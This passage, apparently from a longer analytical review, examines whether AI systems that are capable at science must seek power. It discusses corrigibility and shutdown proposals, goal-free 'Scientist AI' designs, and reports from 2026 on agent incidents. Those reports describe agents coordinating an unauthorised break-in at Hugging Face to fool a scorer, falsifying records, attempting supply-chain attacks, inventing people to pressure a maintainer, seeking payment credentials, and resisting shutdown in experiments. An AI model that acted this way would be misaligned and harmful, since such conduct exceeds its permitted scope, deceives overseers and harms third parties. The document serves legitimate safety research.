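In principle, none of these limits has to make the system less capable. Thorstad describes walking his dog, which picks up something it wants to eat but drops it when he asks, because it prefers to obey when given an order. Similarly, a system might prefer to keep working in general but prefer to stop when someone asks. This preference would not guarantee corrigibility, because a system that expected the order might avoid receiving it, as a clever dog might by running out of earshot.

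The philosopher Elliott Thornley has studied this difficulty formally. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In his model, the agent can leave the button alone, press it, or act to make it less likely that anyone will press it. From six assumptions about the agent, including that its preferences are not circular and that it neither likes nor dislikes tampering with the button in itself, he proves that an agent will reliably try to prevent the pressing if it prefers the outcome it expects when the button stays unpressed. An agent with the opposite preference will reliably press the button itself.

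The theorem allows for an agent that has neither preference, and Thornley proposes to train agents of this kind. They would have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. They would have no preference between a short run and a long one, which is different from liking both equally. Someone who can't decide between becoming a lawyer and a painter will probably still be undecided if the law firm adds £100 to the salary. If they had liked both careers equally, the extra £100 would have led them to choose law.

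Here is how the proposal could work. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people will shut a machine down after one day, and otherwise it runs for two days. It produces 10 units in a one-day run and 25 in a two-day run, so its average is 17.5. By giving up one unit, it could block the button and reduce the chance of an early shutdown to 10%. Its average would then be

0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 24 = 22.5

A machine that maximizes its average output will block the button. Thornley's machine compares runs only with others of the same length. Blocking the button gives it 9 units instead of 10 if it runs for one day, and 24 instead of 25 if it runs for two. Since blocking is worse in both cases, the machine doesn't block the button.

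The example depends on the machine losing one unit if it blocks shutdown. Suppose the machine could move its program to faster computers outside its owners' reach. Its output would rise whether it ran for one day or two, so it would prefer to move, and its owners would lose control as a side effect. The proposal removes a reason to resist shutdown but gives the machine no reason to preserve people's control, which is the last of the four requirements for corrigibility.

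*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) takes a related approach, attaching a shutdown instruction to each act the machine could carry out. One condition is that the machine's preferences between acts and its preferences about shutdown should be independent of each other. Non-Archimedean utilities let one consideration outrank another completely. A designer could use them to rank obedience to a shutdown order above output, so that no increase in output would justify ignoring the order.

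### Values that cost power under competition

Even if a system's goals leave its ability intact, it may lose power to rivals whose goals take fewer resources to pursue. Suppose two AI systems start with equal resources and reinvest what they earn. The first grows by 10% a year. The second spends some of its income on keeping rivers clean and people safe, so it grows by 9%. After a century, the first system has about two and a half times the resources of the second, whose share of the total has fallen from 50% to 29%. If the second system instead gave up a tenth of its resources once, at the start, and then grew as fast as the first, its share would stay at about 47%.

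In his 2019 post *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers whether having good values must mean having less influence in the long run. He imagines that people control 99% of the world's resources and an AI system whose goals conflict with theirs controls 1%. The people could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group gained influence as effectively as the AI did, each could expect to end up with as much influence as the AI, and people would keep 99% of the total. Christiano credits this argument to Jessica Taylor.

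The argument depends on what he calls the strategy-stealing assumption. This is the assumption that, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to shape the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has a comparable strategy that would give them about as much influence. That influence must also be flexible, so that they can decide later what to use it for. For example, if the AI builds solar power stations to make paperclips, the people can build solar power stations too and decide later how to use the electricity.

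If the assumption holds, decent values are no great handicap, and competition doesn't create many exceptions to premise 4. Christiano discusses several ways it could fail, the most important being that people may not know how to align AI. Their rivals would then have superhuman planners, while people would have none they could trust. People are also fragile, so an unaligned AI could threaten to release a deadly virus that would not affect it, and people could not make the same threat in return. Some people care less about the long run than the AI does, though Christiano thinks this may give the AI only a one-time advantage, as the single expense did in the example. He adds that people may hand their resources to an unaligned system because it seems like a good idea at the time.

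People also limit their AI systems if they insist on understanding every step of a plan, because they then can't copy a rival's plan that is too subtle for them to follow. They could instead let trusted AI systems evaluate it, but this again depends on having solved alignment.

People may also take power away from a system because of what they believe about its goals. Grace argues that AI systems have a serious disadvantage as employees because employers don't understand them well enough to know what they value. When trust matters, employers might prefer a slightly less competent human or a simpler tool. This distrust affects harmless systems as much as harmful ones. A system that openly wanted to turn the world into paperclips would presumably fare worse, but it could avoid this added penalty if it could hide its goal.

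### Which of these goals a working scientist could have

Armstrong says it is hard to see how an agent that wants to be less efficient could have become intelligent in the first place. A similar argument applies to how AI systems are selected. Developers train systems, test them, and keep the ones that do good research. A system that made itself stupid or switched itself off at the first opportunity would fail the tests. So a system that already works as a scientist probably doesn't have such a goal, even if many such goals are possible in theory.

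This is a good reply to the worry that premise 4 might hold for randomly chosen goals but not for real systems' goals. However, the tests exclude only goals that interfere with the research, and most of the exceptions don't interfere with it.

| Goal or limit | Main effect on power | Would tests of research ability exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| To be stupid or shut down | Removes ability | Yes, unless the wish takes effect later |
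| To raise one's own reward | Leaves ability idle, or wastes it through neglect | Only if the system can already change the reward itself |
| Short-term goals | Leave ability idle | No |
| Goals the system can satisfy | Leave ability idle | No |
| Conflicting motives | Usually leave ability idle | Only if they disrupt the research |
| Built-in limits | Leave ability idle if they work as intended | Only if they disrupt the research |
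| Values costly to hold under competition | Let rivals gain power | Not in the laboratory |

Short-term goals don't weaken a system's ability to do research, because most research consists of short tasks. A system that cares only about finishing this week's experiment can do it very well, and its developers can give it another the next week. The system never has to care about the five-year programme that the experiments belong to. Goals that can be fully satisfied don't weaken it either, for a similar reason. If users ask for a compound that binds to a certain protein, a system that stops once it finds one has done what they asked.

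A corrigible system can also be a good scientist. Leaving its shutdown button alone doesn't make it worse at chemistry while nobody presses the button. The selection argument therefore gives no reason to expect a successful AI scientist either to have such limits or to lack them.

A system that wanted to become stupid, but only in 2050, could still pass tests of scientific capability. Bostrom discusses a philosopher's example of a man who cares about his own suffering in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a future Tuesday. Despite this strange preference, the man can still plan superbly. Similarly, the system could be a good scientist until 2050, and until then it would have the power that comes with its science.

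A more realistic example of a delayed effect is a system whose goal is to raise its own reward. While it can't reach the reward signal, it can get a high reward only by doing good research, so it passes every test. If it later becomes able to change the signal directly, it may stop doing research. But by then it is also more capable, and if it plans far ahead, it has reason to prevent people from changing the signal back.

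### Whether safe limits would cripple the system

The limits matter most if developers can make them strong enough for safety without ruining the system. In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, Bensinger argues that this is very hard for systems powerful enough to perform what he calls a pivotal act, such as stopping every other developer from building a dangerous AI. He thinks even the most careful developers of such systems will probably fail unless they make substantial breakthroughs in alignment.

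Bensinger argues in part that a researcher doing hard science has to direct an enormous amount of thought at the few questions that matter, because it is easy to spend a lifetime on side issues. A system that does this well is already strategic about its own thinking, and he expects it to be much harder to keep such a system from being strategic about the outside world as well.

Corrigibility, as Bensinger describes it, requires a system that can get around almost any obstacle to its goal but does not try to get around its operators' wish to stop or redirect it. Researchers at MIRI looked for a coherent description of an agent that would let people shut it down without also trying to get them to do so, and they did not find one. Bensinger adds that some arguments against accepting correction may first appear at high levels of intelligence, in which case tests on weaker systems would not reveal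 them.

Forbidding topics has a different weakness, which is that subjects overlap. A chemist who could not think about poisons could not check whether a new drug was toxic. If developers forbid only a narrow list of thoughts, the system may arrive at an unlisted plan that is nearly identical to a forbidden one. If they also forbid everything related, the system can no longer do its job. Bensinger also points out that nobody knows how to specify which topics are dangerous.

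An obvious drawback of mild optimisation is that a system that doesn't try very hard may not solve very hard problems. Bensinger also warns that a mild optimiser may build a stronger one. If a system dislikes effort but can write software, the easiest way for it to get a task done may be to write a program without that dislike. Omohundro raises the same difficulty for a machine that feels revulsion at changing its own code. It could build another machine to do the computing it won't do itself.

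These arguments show that simple limits have loopholes, but they give weaker support to the claim that every limit must either fail or cripple the system. Thornley's proposal, which came after MIRI's search, gives a consistent description of an agent that neither resists shutdown nor seeks it, at least when tampering with the button has some downside for the agent. Such an agent still tries to produce as much as it can in a run of any given length. It does lose some capability, because an agent with no preference between short and long runs has no reason to buy a backup generator if a power cut counts as the end of a run, though its owners could buy one themselves.

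Grace replies that customers would have reason to prefer more restrained systems. If very single-minded systems tend to do damage, they will also cause smaller problems for their users, who can rarely describe exactly what they want. She observes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in ways nobody foresaw. The argument is weaker for harm to other people than for harm to the customer, and Grace accepts that the market would probably produce more single-minded systems than would be best for society.

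Thorstad agrees with Bensinger that the limits have a serious drawback. He thinks researchers' technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", meaning that they make systems perform much worse. But he draws a different conclusion, because he finds the arguments that systems would dangerously resist shutdown incomplete. He wants better evidence of how common and how serious such resistance is before developers decide whether to accept the loss in performance.

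How much performance developers can give up for safety depends on what they want the system to do. A system that designs better catalysts at half the speed of an unrestricted one would still be very useful, but half the speed may not be enough for a system that has to stop unrestricted ones from taking control. Bensinger expects that once the technology is widely available, somebody will eventually run a powerful system without the restrictions, and the restricted system would then face a competitor that had lost no performance to safety.

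## Whether scientific ability requires goals

A system that developers restrict for safety may lose to an unrestricted one, but both have goals. Developers might instead build a system without goals that answers scientific questions but doesn't act on the answers. Nobody would then have to worry about how it might use its power. Several researchers, most of them at MIRI, doubt that such a system could do very hard science.

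### Why hard science might bring goals with it

Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, set out the case in most detail. They have in mind projects on the scale of curing cancer or building the first atomic bomb. They call a task hard if very few possible courses of action succeed, people can specify the task only by its outcome, the work raises problems unlike any in the system's training, and solving those problems takes many different skills. Writing simple software is useful but isn't hard in this sense, and they accept that an AI system could do it safely.

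A cook who follows a recipe has instructions for every step, while a cook who hears only "bake a cake" has to find the steps. Nobody has a recipe for curing cancer. We can say what would count as a cure, such as a treatment that removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed, but we can't list the actions that lead to one. Let G stand for success, A for the system's actions and S for the state of the world afterwards. A goal that depends only on the outcome has the property

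P(G | S, A) = P(G | S)

The researchers have succeeded if the patient is well, however they achieved it. A rule such as "never lie" instead concerns the actions themselves. Barnett and Gillen expect real systems to combine goals with such rules, as in chess, where the rules limit the moves and checkmate defines success.

Research projects also run into unforeseen problems. Suppose a project has 20 stages, each of which can go wrong in ten ways, and the right response at any stage depends on everything that happened earlier. A system that stored all its responses in advance would have to prepare for 10²⁰ histories. A system that works toward the intended outcome, and finds a response whenever something goes wrong, has to solve only 20 problems. The numbers are invented, but this difference is why Barnett and Gillen expect capable systems to work the second way. They add that a system that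 has overcome a hundred obstacles on its way to some outcome can probably overcome another of roughly the same kind.

Some of the knowledge a project requires won't exist when the system's training ends. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, for example, had to invent Monte Carlo methods, which use random sampling to do difficult calculations. A person could decide what the system should learn next, but would have to understand both the research and what the system can't yet do. Barnett and Gillen think this would keep research close to human speed. If the person approved whatever learning the system proposed, the system would be directing its own learning.

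They conclude that a system able to do such work will be "approximately consequentialist", meaning goal-directed, but imperfectly. For example, a walking robot may recover from a gentle push but not from a fall. People often give up on their goals, yet they have been consequentialist enough to reshape the world.

This conclusion allows for quite modest goals. It covers a system that overcomes every obstacle to a finished rocket design and then stops, and one that takes its goal from each new instruction. To show that such systems are dangerous, Barnett and Gillen add that training gives developers only loose control over goals, because many goals can produce the same behaviour. They imagine developers who penalize a puzzle-solving system for hacking the program that checks its answers. The system may learn not to hack, or it may learn the false belief that hacking doesn't work. It stops hacking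 in training either way, but if it learned the false belief, it may start again once it discovers the truth.

People, rather than the system, could also keep track of the intended outcome. They could break a project into questions, put each to a system that doesn't know what the project is for, and decide what to ask next. Barnett and Gillen object that this would be too slow. The ability they have in mind would make research about 30 times as fast, so people could do only about a thirtieth of the work they now do on each project. A laboratory that aimed to work only three times as fast could leave far more of the direction to its staff. The argument is therefore strongest for projects that must go much faster than people can follow.

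### Wanting things "in the behaviorist sense"

Soares defends a similar link in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. To people who said that language models had turned out not to want much, contrary to MIRI's predictions, he replied that the models of the time were also bad at long tasks, such as new large-scale engineering projects, and that these were more or less the same fact. He says a system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever is going on inside it. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

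A commenter pointed out that a language model can meet this definition too easily. Suppose someone asks it how to get X, given the obstacles so far, and connects its answers to machinery that carries them out. The combined system will pursue X, then switch to Y as soon as the person asks for Y. The commenter thought such a model could be adequate for long tasks and still not want anything in the sense that matters for AI risk. Another reader defended Soares, saying that a system which wants only what it is instructed to want would be very safe, but would still count as wanting things.

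Both sides can accept that something in this arrangement pursues X. They disagree about whether the goal must be inside the trained model, where nobody can easily read or change it, or can remain in an instruction a person wrote. Soares deliberately left what is inside the system out of the definition, so it can't be used to settle this.

Readers also questioned how much science involves the kind of persistence he describes. One accepted the link for planning, where surprises keep arising, but was less sure about design tasks such as drawing up blueprints for a rocket. This distinction works best for a single design, because over a whole research programme prototypes fail and somebody has to decide what to try next.

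### Ngo and Yudkowsky on scientific reasoning

In 2021, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo debated how far AI could advance science without having goals. Ngo observed that AI had met several "grand challenges" with much less generality than people expected. The algorithm that succeeded at chess, for example, was useless for almost anything else. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* reproduces a document in which he expected this to continue until AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many types of scientific research. Yudkowsky expected the danger to come sooner, and said the world would end before AI passed an unrestricted Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person.

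In mathematics, Ngo's forecast has held up well, since AI systems have settled problems that specialists had failed to solve. But most of these systems are general language models that can also write software and follow instructions. They are much less like the chess program than he suggested, so their success is weak evidence that scientific ability can stay narrow.

Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, summarized Yudkowsky's reasoning in the Alignment Newsletter (2022). In Shah's summary, a plan that would change the world has to be "consequentialist" because the simplest way to produce one is to reason about what its steps would lead to, and developers will build the simplest kind of planner first. Ngo answered that a system could do this reasoning without having goals of its own. For example, it might work out the best plan for a hypothetical scenario and report it without choosing its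 words to influence anyone.

Yudkowsky suspected that scientific thinking might already involve goals. A comment on *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment plans* quotes him asking whether a predictor might contain "a little goal-oriented mind" that solves science problems as people do. Such a mind would build hypotheses to serve the goal of prediction, and would work backwards from what it needed to predict.

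Good science surely involves choosing which thoughts to pursue. A mathematician who tries a lemma because it might lead to the theorem is acting to achieve an outcome. But that outcome is a proof, and the mathematician can want it badly without caring what anyone does with it. Yudkowsky's worry requires that a system which pursues outcomes in its thinking also comes to pursue them in the world. This might happen if seizing more computers helped with the proof and the system knew how to get them. But a system that could only rearrange symbols would have no occasion to learn how.

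### The argument from random plans

Bensinger's view that the danger lies in plans would apply even to Ngo's planner. In his basic reasons for MIRI, he argues for this view using a superhumanly ambitious aim, such as fast whole-brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer). If a plan were picked at random from all the possible written plans that would achieve this aim, with shorter plans more likely to be picked, Bensinger thinks that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, no matter who did it.

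A plan for something very difficult usually involves gaining enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. The plan is also more likely to succeed if it includes gathering resources and removing threats. People need resources such as food, water and air, and they could be a threat to the plan because they might build a rival AI system.

A rough calculation, again with invented numbers, shows why the aim has to be very hard. Suppose each extra binary digit halves a plan's chance of being picked. Adding a ten-digit instruction to gather resources first makes a plan 1,024 times less likely to be picked. If one plan in a trillion works without the instruction and one in a million works with it, the instruction makes success a million times as likely. A successful plan is then nearly 1,000 times as likely to include the instruction as to lack it. But if the aim is so easy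 that the instruction only raises the success rate from one in ten to one in five, a successful plan is about 500 times as likely to lack the instruction as to include it.

Gathering resources doesn't have to hurt anyone, since a plan might only involve borrowing money. Bensinger needs the stronger claim that most successful plans would take so much, or remove threats so thoroughly, that nobody would survive. He gives reasons to fear this but doesn't estimate how common such plans are.

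The comparison with real AI systems is the weakest part of the argument. Bensinger says that machine learning is on track to produce things more like random plans than like the plans of a civilization of human geniuses, though he concedes in a footnote that neither is a particularly good approximation. Developers usually start with a model trained on human writing, so its first ideas for a research project will resemble ideas that people have had, and people's research plans rarely involve killing everyone. Later training can weaken this resemblance, because developers who let a model try many strategies and reward whatever succeeds come closer to drawing at random from the plans that work. Bensinger's comparison therefore fits worst where developers reward something other than results.

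Bensinger doesn't think imitating people solves the problem. He says you don't need to be a human to model humans, any more than you need to be a cloud to model clouds, so a superb imitator could be a very alien process. He may be right, but the same reasoning also supports the other side, since a system could perhaps model agents without being an agent.

### A scientist made of theories and answers

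The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio hopes to build a "Scientist AI" that would be intelligent but have no goals, and would only calculate probabilities. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which proposes the system, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into three parts: intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goal-directedness, which they define as preferring one outcome to another. They claim that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe.

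It would have two components. A world model would generate theories that explain the data, and an inference machine would use the theories to answer questions. Each theory gets a weight proportional to

2^(−L) × P(data | theory)

where L is the length of the theory in binary digits. Short theories that fit the data well therefore count most. To answer a question, the inference machine averages the predictions of all the theories according to their weights.

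Suppose two theories about a new drug fit the data equally well, and one is three digits shorter. The shorter theory gets eight times the weight of the longer one, or 8/9 of the total. If the shorter theory implies that the drug is safe and the longer one implies a 90% chance of liver damage, the system reports a 10% risk. A system that kept only the theory with the most weight would report no risk.

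Bengio and colleagues separate the world model from the inference machine because describing how something works is often much easier than working out what follows. The rules of Go fit on a page of computer code, but playing well takes a large neural network. Likewise, the laws of physics are short, but using them to calculate the properties of a molecule can be too slow to be practical. Bengio and colleagues expect the world model to need relatively little real data. It could then generate as many practice problems for the inference machine to learn from as the developers' computers can handle.

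The design also treats text differently than a language model does. If a document contains the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", an ordinary language model learns to write such sentences. Scientist AI would record that somebody wrote it, and consider possible causes, such as the claim being true or the writer's motives. The system could then estimate whether a claim is true instead of whether people would make it. It would treat a person's wish to survive as something to explain rather than copy.

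Bengio and colleagues also explain how the system could help with experiments. If two theories are equally likely and predict opposite results, a reliable experiment would settle the question and yield one bit of information. If they predict the same result, it would yield none. A separate network would learn to propose experiments expected to yield a lot of information, people would carry them out, and the results would be added to the data.

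This partly answers Barnett and Gillen, because the system can suggest what to investigate without having a cure as its goal. But the most informative experiment about the world in general may have nothing to do with cancer, so people still have to specify the purpose. Choosing experiments for what they reveal also comes close to choosing actions for their effects. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this risk and warn that the system must not be able to raise its score by tampering with the source of the information.

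Even an honest prediction can change events. If people trust a forecast that a bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure. When several predictions would each come true if announced, a system that picks one also determines what happens. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose asking the system what would happen if its answer were deleted before anyone read it. They also propose giving the system no memory between questions, so that it couldn't carry a goal from one to the next.

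Goals might still emerge unintentionally. Bengio and colleagues reply that a theory with a hidden agenda would have to be longer, and so would start with less weight. Ten extra binary digits would divide its initial weight by 1,024. This is reassuring about an ideal version of the system, but a real neural network would only approximate the ideal, and the approximation might contain something, such as a goal, that the theories do not. Bengio and colleagues want more research on this problem, and say that nobody has yet shown that their planned methods will work at the scale of the largest current models.

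### Progress in 2026

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to make the safety argument precise. Many of them work at LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded. Their main rule is that developers must never reward or select a version of the predictor because of what happened after people used its predictions. The predictor can forecast the consequences of its answers, but training gives it no reason to prefer some consequences to others.

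They then bound the chance that training produces a predictor that would enable serious harm even when a safety filter checks its output:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Suppose all possible predictors are grouped by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training starts, and C is the most that training could multiply such a share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

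Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a harmful plan would require many coordinated mistakes. Suppose a plan succeeds only if the predictor wrongly calls 40 separate steps safe. If each mistake has an independent one in ten chance, the chance of all 40 is 10⁻⁴⁰. But mistakes often have a common cause. If a single misconception caused all 40, the chance of making them all would be one in ten. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that their estimate can fail if harmful errors tend to be ones that barely affect the training objective.

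The result therefore depends on assumptions about neural networks that still need testing. The paper also sets requirements for a program that would turn documents into records of who claimed what, but it doesn't supply the program. It doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes due to missing data, or the safety of agents that people build around the predictor. The 2026 work makes the proposal clearer and easier to check, but it doesn't demonstrate an AI scientist without goals.

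Bengio and colleagues address the objection that a competitive system must be active because it has to run experiments, look things up and adapt. They would put any necessary agency into a "scaffold", separate code that calls the predictor and that people can read and audit. If developers instead trained the predictor by letting it act and rewarding the results, the safety argument would no longer apply.

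Using a scaffold addresses the worry about hidden goals better than the worry about hard tasks. A simple scaffold would be easy to audit, but it might not handle the unforeseen problems in the 20-stage project. A scaffold sophisticated enough to handle them would itself be pursuing an outcome, although someone would have written that outcome down. The paper does not cover how to build one.

The predictor could also be useful even if it never leads a research project. *AI Safety* (2026) treats it as one safeguard among others. If an agent proposed to install a software patch, for example, the predictor could estimate what the patch would do, while the other safeguards provided independent checks and controls.

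### Bounded services and abstract problems

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler argued that very capable AI need not be a single agent. It could consist of many services, each performing a limited task with limited time and resources. One service might propose designs for a catalyst, another look for flaws and a third plan the tests, while people chose among the results. Services would also develop new services, so AI could improve quickly even though no part of it had long-term aims.

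Much commercial software already works this way. A factory would be of little use to a service that only looks for flaws in catalysts. The difficulty is again coordination. Somebody has to notice that the tests have failed for an unexpected reason and decide which services to call next. If people do this, their speed limits the project. If a coordinating service does it, Barnett and Gillen's argument applies to that service, even if it doesn't apply to the others.

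Another possibility is to keep a system's problems away from the real world altogether. A reader of Barnett and Gillen's argument held that an AI system is directly dangerous only if it chooses its output because of the output's effects on the future. If a problem can be solved without doing this, the reader expected training to find a solution that ignores the future, because such a solution is simpler. A chess program, for instance, can treat chess as an abstract game even though people play it on real boards.

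One of the pair replied that chess and formal proofs are special because we can write down exactly what counts as a solution, whereas a good fusion rocket has to work when somebody builds it. A system that never considered what would happen to its design couldn't tell that the metal would be too weak in the shape required. The same person allowed for a loophole, in which the system designs a rocket for imaginary people in an imaginary universe similar enough to ours for the design to work here. The reader agreed that this was more or less the idea, but thought the imaginary universe shouldn't be too realistic. A simulation for designing a fusion reactor probably shouldn't include the political opponents who might block its construction, because a system could then learn how to defeat them.

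This could work well where people already understand the relevant physics, but much less well for a disease whose mechanism is unknown.

### Power for whoever asks

Suppose one of these designs succeeds, and a laboratory has an AI system that is superb at science but has no goals. Its answers would still enable people to make new medicines and weapons, and whoever could question it would have that power. The capacity claim would then apply to the asker's goals instead of the system's.

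Someone could also use a system without goals to build an agent. Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could ask a predictor what an agent would do to achieve some aim, take the predicted action, report what happened and ask again. A short program could do this in place of the user. Together, the predictor and the program would be an agent with the user's aim and superhuman knowledge of science, even though the predictor would be no more goal-directed than before.

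As a defence, Bengio and colleagues propose having another copy of the predictor estimate the harm an answer could do, and withholding the answer if the estimate is above a threshold. Anyone who controls the software can remove this check, and the researchers accept that technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties.

A well-meaning user could also cause harm by accident. If Bensinger is right about very hard aims, someone who asks for the plan most likely to succeed might get one that takes far more from other people than the user intended. An honest predictor could accurately warn the user, but only if the user thought to ask. The warning would prevent the harm only if the user was willing to give up the plan.

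## What current AI agents do with the abilities they have

AI companies already run many agents, which are language models that pursue goals by using a computer and taking many steps without a person approving each one. In 2026, several agents broke into computers without authorisation, which is some evidence about the behaviour claim, that capable systems will try to get more power.

Most of this happened during cybersecurity tests. Testers ask an agent to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof of success. Because the task is itself an attack, we learn little from an attack alone and more from whether the agent stayed inside the practice network and, if it left, whether it was seeking power in general or only a way to finish the task.

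### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a collection of such tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent had to get its flag by exploiting one particular weakness in a program, and its instructions ruled out any other route. ExploitGym's designers estimate that the required route is impossible in 30% to 40% of the programs. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of those then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

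OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research examine the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce flags without doing the tasks. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag they had obtained the wrong way, so they looked for ways to fool it. They seem to have broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI was not running any such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

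More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in. They recognised that it was unethical and outside their task, but they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and they tended to help one another. One researcher noted that the agents' training had included some collaboration, which may explain why they joined so readily.

The agents gained a good deal of power, including control of an internal OpenAI system and the use of a computer that another company had rented. They mostly used this power to reach the scorer. An agent that had coordinated much of the work hoped that Hugging Face's computers were connected to the ExploitGym tasks. When the agents it assigned to check found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, although its record ends soon afterwards. An agent that valued access for its own sake would have had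 no reason to lose interest.

Many agents also took risks with their own runs. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that might crash them, so that the others could learn from the result. This is only modest evidence against a strong drive to survive, because an agent that expects to fail anyway loses little by stopping early.

The investigation had serious limits. About 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model that the investigators couldn't question. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model older than GPT-6 Astra. The investigators had to use Sol itself to analyse more than a thousand very long records, and METR could not rule out that Sol misled them. The investigators did not study whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

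### Tests at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed an incident of its own in August. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve simulated networks. AISI had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block attacks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

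Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. These rates are rough, partly because the runs weren't fully independent. One agent left behind accounts and public messages, which later agents found and used.

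In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm from any of the actions. It attributes them to the agents' persistence in trying to solve the challenge, and reports that no agent tried to break out of the test environment or attack the institute's systems.

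AISI tested GPT-6 Astra for the same kind of behaviour before its release, this time using language models to simulate everything the agent interacted with. The classifiers were off again, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automated.

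### An agent that looked for money

Anthropic has also examined four incidents from its own cybersecurity tests. The agents were told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected, and they gained access to real companies' systems. As in AISI's tests, the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards.

Mythos 5 caused the most serious of these incidents by publishing a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. The agent needed an email address to publish the package, and it needed a phone number to register the address. It tried to use payment credentials and find cryptocurrency to buy the number. When this failed, it found a free email service and continued.

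This looks like a textbook instrumental goal, since an agent with no interest in money sought it because it would help. It also shows how limited such a goal can be, because the agent had no further use for the money once there was a free route.

Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task in any of the four incidents. It is judging its own products, but it has agreed to let METR investigate independently. It also searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as severe. That suggests such behaviour is rare, although many of those records come from settings where the model had no opportunity to attack anyone.

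### Experiments on shutdown and resources

Incidents have no control group, so we can't tell from them alone what would have happened if the agent had less at stake. In experiments, researchers can change one condition at a time.

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of the nonprofit Palisade Research had models work through simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut them down. Several models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism despite instructions not to interfere. In one condition the rate reached 97%. The rate depended heavily on the wording of the instructions, including how clearly they required the model to allow the shutdown and whether they hinted at its survival.

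Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, argued that the models had received conflicting orders, to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would stop them from finishing. When they told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. This suggests that the models they tested were trying to finish the task rather than preserve themselves. A further check would be to announce the shutdown after the last problem. Resistance at that point would suggest that a model was trying to keep itself running, since it would have no problems left to finish.

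*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) studied how models handle resources in a simulated world where they needed energy to stay alive. When energy was plentiful, the agents often shared it. When it was extremely scarce, the strongest models attacked other agents for it at rates above 80%. Scarcity affected the agents' behavior, but the models could have been following the usual plot of games and stories in which characters starve.

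These experiments date from 2025, so they tested older models than those in the 2026 incidents. None gave a model the chance to acquire resources its task didn't require.

### Competing explanations

Reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure, best fits the Hugging Face attack. The agents spent days trying to deceive a scorer. At least 20% of those METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with records of their actions, and about 7% of the records contained small falsifications. In every case METR saw where agents explained this interest, the aim they gave was to fool the automated scorer, not people. Cheating is also common in less dramatic settings. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

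This explanation fits Mythos 5's invented identities less well, because they had nothing to do with how anyone would score the test. The agent was trying to get the flag. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never intended.

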